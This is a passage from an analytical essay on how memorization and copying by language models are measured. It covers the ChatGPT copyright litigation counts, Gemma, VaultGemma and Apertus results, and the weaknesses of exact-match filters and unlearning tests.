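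The publishers want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to treat as established that ChatGPT's logs contain "substantial and systematic" copying of their work. The public counts do not support the second request. If the judge agreed to it, the finding would be a penalty for OpenAI's conduct, not a measurement, so it should not be cited as evidence of how often ChatGPT copies. The publishers' own experts reported rates no higher than OpenAI's, though they also had to use the disputed logs.

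PPC Land reports that the publishers are holding back their claims about ChatGPT's outputs until the court decides the sanctions motion. OpenAI repeated its count of 24 in a brief of 23 October, and the court had not ruled when the tracking site PayAuthors summarised that brief in *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). The parties had asked for written arguments to end on 6 November, and ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) noted that this made a decision within the year less likely.

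### Shorter matches in everyday writing

Rates from ordinary use look very different when researchers search for any text on the web instead of particular plaintiffs' works. Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, gave chatbots everyday tasks such as writing a letter or a tutorial. They looked for stretches of at least 50 characters, about eight or nine words, that also appeared word for word in a large collection of web text. They scored each output by the share of its characters inside such stretches.

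For some kinds of task, up to 15% of the chatbots' text overlapped with text on the web. In a 300-word letter that would be 45 words, which could be one copied paragraph or five stock phrases of nine words each. To see how much overlap is normal, the researchers ran the same search on text people had written for the same tasks, and found far less. The OpenAI briefs include no such baseline. A baseline would help in judging the shortest matches, though long passages hardly need one.

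The 15% is more than 100,000 times the 0.00012% from the ChatGPT logs, but the two figures don't conflict because they measure different things. The 15% is the share of characters that fall in nine-word runs found on any page in the collection. The 0.00012% is the share of conversations with a match to the publishers' articles. A developer could cite the lower figure to show that its chatbot almost never copies the news, and a critic could cite the higher one to show that chatbots often reuse existing phrases.

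Averages hide rare bad cases here too. Aerni and colleagues studied scenarios in which no user was trying to extract anything, and still found some outputs whose entire text was already on the web. Changing the prompt reduced the average overlap but did not reliably prevent the worst cases.

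## How the measure changes developers' safety claims

Developers also try to prevent copying by filtering a model's outputs, changing its training or making it unlearn particular texts. They then publish a test result to show that the defence worked, but this result can mislead when the defence and the test are based on the same kind of match.

### Blocking exact repeats

In *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models* (2022), Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues built a decoder that checks each token before adding it to the output. If the token would complete a ten-token sequence that occurs in the training data, the decoder rejects it and chooses another. A decoder with a complete list of these sequences could never copy ten tokens in a row, so its exact-match rate would be zero by construction.

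The team stored the sequences in a Bloom filter, the compact kind of list that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT. A filter for every ten-token sequence in the Pile would have taken 40.5 gigabytes. The experiments kept only sequences with at least ten copies, which reduced it to 1.6 gigabytes. Without the filter, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo reproduced more than 12,000 test passages exactly. With it, the model reproduced four, about a 3,000-fold reduction in copying as measured by exact match. Those four had too few copies to be in the filter.

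Many of the filtered outputs were still near-copies of the training text. The model often made a small change in spelling, punctuation or spacing and then went back to the original text. The average BLEU score of the filtered outputs was about 0.6 at every model size. In 0.16% of cases the filter made the output noticeably more similar to the training text. The researchers found the same weakness in GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, which at the time blocked suggestions that matched about 150 characters of public code. It still produced near-copies, sometimes in response to ordinary excerpts from much-copied code.

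Ippolito and colleagues used the BLEU threshold of 0.75 described earlier to decide which outputs were near-copies. They also calculated a character-level edit distance, which may be why a later survey describes their test as an edit-distance test. In their appendix, they describe every example above 0.75 as unmistakable memorization, but in the main text they warn that a human judge might not agree in all cases. The threshold therefore reflects a few researchers' reading of examples, not a measured error rate.

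### What five edits allow

In its model reports, Google instead counts an output as a near match if its edit distance from the original is at most 10%, which allows five edits in a 50-token continuation. The table compares this rule with the BLEU threshold, assuming each wrong token occurs nowhere else in the passage.

| Wrong tokens, of 50 | Edits | Within 10%? | BLEU | Above 0.75? | Longest shared run |
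|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 50 | 1 | yes | 0.98 | yes | 49 |
| Tokens 1, 11, 21, 31 and 41 | 5 | yes | 0.76 | yes | 9 |
| Tokens 5, 15, 25, 35 and 45 | 5 | yes | 0.73 | no | 9 |
| The last 6 | 6 | no | 0.88 | yes | 44 |
| The last 12 | 12 | no | 0.75 | yes, barely | 38 |

The second row shows the smallest change that would get a copied passage past the ten-token filter. If the prompt is training text, the decoder has to change the first token and then every tenth one. The result has exactly five edits, so the 10% rule would flag it but an exact-match test would not.

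The two rules disagree on the last three rows, although most readers would call all five outputs copies. The last output repeats 38 tokens, or about 28 words, before it departs from the original. That is nearly twice the 15 words of "Männer" that the Munich court found infringing, yet the 10% rule excludes this output.

Neither rule accounts for which words are wrong. *Mitigating Approximate Memorization in Language Models via Dissimilarity Learned Policy* (2023) gives an invented training sentence containing a name, an address and a phone number. If a model gets only the street name wrong, the output fails an exact-match test even though it reveals the phone number. Its BLEU score is 84.9%. An output with the right street but an invented phone number scores 94.3% by the same formula, because a wrong word at the end of a sentence breaks fewer word sequences than one in the middle. Both outputs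 are one edit away from the original. A privacy test therefore has to check the private details.

### The rates in model reports

Google has counted both exact and near matches since its first Gemma models, using 50-token prompts and 50-token targets. In *Gemma* (2024), about 50% more text counted as memorized under the 10% rule than under exact match. *Gemma 2* (2024) reports an exact rate below 0.1%, and for some types of data the near-match rate was no higher. For Gemma 3 (2025), the near-match rate was about 24 times the exact rate on average. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), which used more than 700,000 training documents, reports that the ratio of near to exact matches has risen, citing 1.5 for Gemma and 14 for Gemini 1.5. Google shows the rates for Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.5 as bars on a logarithmic scale and gives no percentages in the text.

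Both kinds of match became rarer from one generation to the next, but exact matches declined much faster. If the ratio of near matches to exact matches rose from 1.5 to 24, the exact rate fell by a factor 16 times larger than the near-match rate did. A hundredfold drop in exact matches would then correspond to only about a sixfold drop in near matches. This estimate is rough because Google drew a new sample for each model, but it shows how much a developer could overstate progress by publishing only the exact rate.

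Google's description of near matches as "a less severe form of memorization" is doubtful as a general rule. A song lyric with five wrong tokens in 50 is still recognisable, and an address with one wrong word may identify the right house.

The rate in *Gemini 2.5* is the share of sampled training passages that the model reproduces, not the share of its ordinary answers that copy training data. The paper defines it as the share of all the model's generations that match training data, but every generation in the test continues a 50-token excerpt from a training document and counts only if it matches the text that follows. Only counts from real conversations can show how often users see a copy.

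The choice of reference text also affects the result. Google first compared Gemma with its older PaLM models using the method from PaLM's own tests. Gemma's reproduction rate was much lower, but Google attributed this to the small overlap between the models' training data. In a second estimate, the rates were about the same.

Google also runs the memorized outputs through a tool that detects personal information. It found none for Gemini 2.5. For Gemma 2, it found no highly sensitive data, but Google reports that 0.00026% of the memorized data, or about one output in 385,000, contained less sensitive personal information. If fewer than 0.1% of outputs were memorized, Google would have had to test hundreds of millions of passages to find one such output, so the figure is more likely a share of all the outputs tested.

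Google considers these numbers too high because the tool ignores context and raises many false alarms. But the tool checks only outputs that match a long stretch of training text. If a model puts John Smith's real phone number into a new sentence, that sentence won't match, so the tool never checks it. Finding no personal information in memorized outputs therefore doesn't mean that the model reveals none.

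A different prompt can also change the result. Google prompted its Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 models 3,750 times with a single repeated character, which sometimes makes a chatbot stop behaving like one. This happened with the Gemini 2.5 models about 59% of the time, and about 0.2% of the resulting text counted as memorized. If the 0.2% is a share of outputs, that is about four outputs. Google found that the memorized text was often boilerplate code or web content.

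A footnote in *Gemma 2* says that "memorization" does not mean that a model "contains" its training data in the sense that someone could retrieve any arbitrary part of it. The Munich judges asked only about particular songs, so a low average memorization rate would not have answered their question.

### No matches in a million passages

The strongest claim in this series concerns a small model that Google trained to protect privacy. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, describe a model with 1 billion parameters trained from the start with differential privacy. This method limits how much any one training sequence can change the weights and adds random noise. It guarantees that for any outcome, such as the model revealing a certain phone number,

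P(outcome, trained with the sequence) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome, trained without it) + δ

For VaultGemma, ε is at most 2 and δ is about one in ten billion. One training sequence can therefore make an outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely, plus a negligible amount. This protection reduces the model's usefulness, which Sinha and colleagues compare to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

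The guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens and counts each copy of a repeated sequence separately. The limit is multiplied by 7.4 for each copy, so it reaches about 22,000 for five copies and about 1.2 million for seven, the most that Google's own sampling could create from one document. Differential privacy therefore guarantees little for text that occurs many times, although the actual effect of the copies may be much smaller than the limit.

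Google tested about a million training passages and detected no exact or near matches. By the 3/n limit applied earlier to the ChatGPT tests, the true rate could still be as high as 0.0003%. The training set has 13 trillion tokens, or 130 billion passages of 100 tokens, so even if the sample was random, the model could have memorized almost 400,000 passages.

In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi kept Google's prompt length, target length and edit-distance rule but chose passages that a model was likely to memorize. They used 14,460 passages from the Pile, each of which they say occurs there at least five times. The table shows the share of these passages that each model completed in one attempt.

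| Match required | VaultGemma 1B | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 7.6% | 10.7% | 10.9% | 13.6% |
| Within 5% edits | 9.8% | 14.6% | 13.3% | 16.5% |
| Within 10% edits | 12.7% | 18.2% | 17.1% | 21.2% |
| Within 20% edits | 18.1% | 24.2% | 23.2% | 27.2% |

VaultGemma completed about 1,100 passages exactly, and its rate rose to 9.8% with five attempts per passage. In one example that is hard to explain as anything but memorization, it supplied the second half of a SHA-1 hash, a code that looks like random digits, when given the first half.

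The privacy method probably still helped. VaultGemma's exact-match rate is about 30% lower than that of Gemma 2 2B, which Google trained with a similar recipe. The gap shrinks to 22% when matches can include up to 20% edits, so it depends partly on the threshold. Gemma 2 2B also has at least twice as many parameters as VaultGemma, and larger models tend to memorize more. However, the comparison is similar with Llama 3.2 1B, which is about VaultGemma's size.

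Google's zero and the 7.6% can both be correct, because the two tests used different passages. The 7.6% can't serve as an estimate for VaultGemma's whole training set, because the benchmark contains only passages that some model had already generated, and outsiders can't check which of them VaultGemma saw. The number of copies is also in doubt. Tiwari and colleagues, who used a collection that appears to come from the same benchmark, say each sequence occurs only once in the Pile. If they are right, the guarantee should have covered these passages much better than Diwan and colleagues assume.

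The choice of passages matters for ordinary models too. Google reports an exact memorization rate below 0.1% for Gemma 2, but the 2B version completed 10.9% of the frequent passages, a rate more than 100 times as high. Google had filtered Gemma 2's training data partly to reduce recitation. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), which covers Google's newest open models, mentions the same precaution but gives no memorization rate, so a buyer cannot tell how well the filtering worked.

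### Planted books in Apertus

A Swiss team took a different approach with Apertus, a pair of open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes training them with Goldfish loss, which skips some tokens in each passage when it corrects the model's predictions. The model never learns to predict those tokens in that passage, so when it later tries to recite it, it has to guess them and tends to drift away from the text.

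The team planted passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, in the training data between 1 and 128 times. It then gave the base models up to 5,000 tokens of a passage and compared the next 500 tokens with the original. The results for the 70-billion-parameter model with 500-token prompts were:

| Times seen in training | ROUGE-L, greedy | ROUGE-L, sampling | Longest shared run, greedy | Distinct tokens in greedy output |
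|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.178 | 0.175 | 1.0% of target | 23% |
| 1 | 0.184 | 0.178 | 1.1% | 22% |
| 128 | 0.188 | 0.180 | 1.3% | 31% |

The similarity scores hardly moved, and the longest shared run rose from about five tokens to six or seven. The last column showed a problem with the test. Real passages had about 54% distinct tokens, but under greedy decoding the model often fell into repetitive loops, which could have kept the scores low even if Goldfish loss gave no protection. The team therefore repeated the test with sampling, which produced normally varied text, and the scores stayed at the baseline.

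ROUGE-L was a good choice for testing goldfish loss. This defence is meant to break up long runs of copied tokens, so a test that measured only run length could have overstated its success. If a model copied 500 tokens but got every tenth one wrong, the longest run would be nine tokens, hardly above the baseline, but ROUGE-L would be 0.9.

Of 10,672 planted passages, 22 were exceptions that scored at least 0.7 on ROUGE-L, and all came from famous works such as the Bible, the US Constitution, Shakespeare's plays and Keats's poems. These texts also occur elsewhere in the training data with different line breaks or spacing. Goldfish loss uses the preceding 50 tokens to decide which tokens to skip, so a shift of one token changes the choice. The model can then learn the words it skipped in one version of a poem from another version.

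This weakness matters for copyright because popular lyrics and much-quoted passages also exist online in many slightly different versions. It also barely shows in an average, since the average ROUGE-L score would have risen by less than 0.002 even if all 22 passages had been perfect copies. Maximum scores are therefore worth publishing too. In *TildeOpen LLM*, the average similarity scores suggested little memorization, but the highest-scoring continuations were very close to individual training documents.

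Both Apertus scores would miss several kinds of copying. A retold plot shares few tokens in order with the original. A model might reproduce a passage only when given a different prompt, such as a title. The 15 words from "Männer" would fill only about 4% of a 500-token target, so one such quotation would be noticeable on its own but barely change the average. The team ran this test on the base models, so the result doesn't show what copying further training for a chatbot might bring out.

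### Testing a defence with something else

Unlearning can also pass one test and fail another. The compression test described earlier recovered facts that a model could no longer complete word for word. In *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (2026), models passed a verbatim check for forgetting a document after a deletion request, but a different prompt could still recover a secret planted with it. Suppressing exact copies can also increase near matches, as in the Pythia experiment, where more outputs had high embedding similarity after the intervention.

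A developer who runs only the completion test can miss copying that occurs without any attempt to extract it. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, compared several kinds of prompts on three open models and searched each model's full training data for matches. Near-verbatim recall was 4 to 57 times higher with prompts from training documents than with everyday sentences. But the largest model, OLMo 3 32B, copied most when it had no prompt at all, with a recall of 0.025 against 0.009 in the completion test.

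How alarming that result is depends on which matches count. Most of the text the models produced without a prompt was duplicated licences, code and templates. The minimum match length also matters. One model's outputs appeared in full in the training data about as often after everyday sentences as after training prompts, but most of the matches after everyday sentences were short phrases such as "Thank you!". For matches of at least 50 tokens, the rate was at most 0.03% after everyday sentences and between 0.14% and 0.52% after training prompts.

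A developer therefore has to test a defence with a measure that the defence was not designed around. A filter for exact sequences needs a near-match test, and a method that depends on identical wording needs a test on texts that exist in several versions. A guarantee for single sequences needs a test on repeated ones. Ideally someone outside the company would run this test, but they would need the training data to do it properly, and most developers keep that private.

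### The price of a looser measure

Developers can reasonably object to this advice, because some of the extra copies a looser measure finds are false alarms, and it can penalise a model for knowing facts. *FictionalQA* (2025) reports that models very often learn a fact without memorizing any document that states it word for word. A test that compared only meaning would count the date of a battle or the side effects of a drug as copied from whichever page the model had read.

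Even a measure of exact wording can count ordinary overlap as copying when the sequences are short. To check how often their filter would block correct answers, Ippolito and colleagues tested it on human-written summaries of US bills. The filter matched 3% of the ten-token sequences, while chance errors in the Bloom filter account for about 1%. Some of the other matches were the names of laws, which an accurate summary has to repeat. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found high ROUGE-L scores for recipe lists, tables and contents pages, which they attribute to templates that the model had learned.

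The objection is strongest against using a loose measure as a filter, where each false alarm can block a correct answer. Ippolito and colleagues give this as a reason not to build their own BLEU rule into a defence. In an audit, a false alarm takes some of a reviewer's time, and the tester can estimate the number of false alarms by running the same measure on text the model wasn't trained on. A developer can therefore keep a strict filter in the product and use a loose measure, with that baseline, to find what the filter misses.
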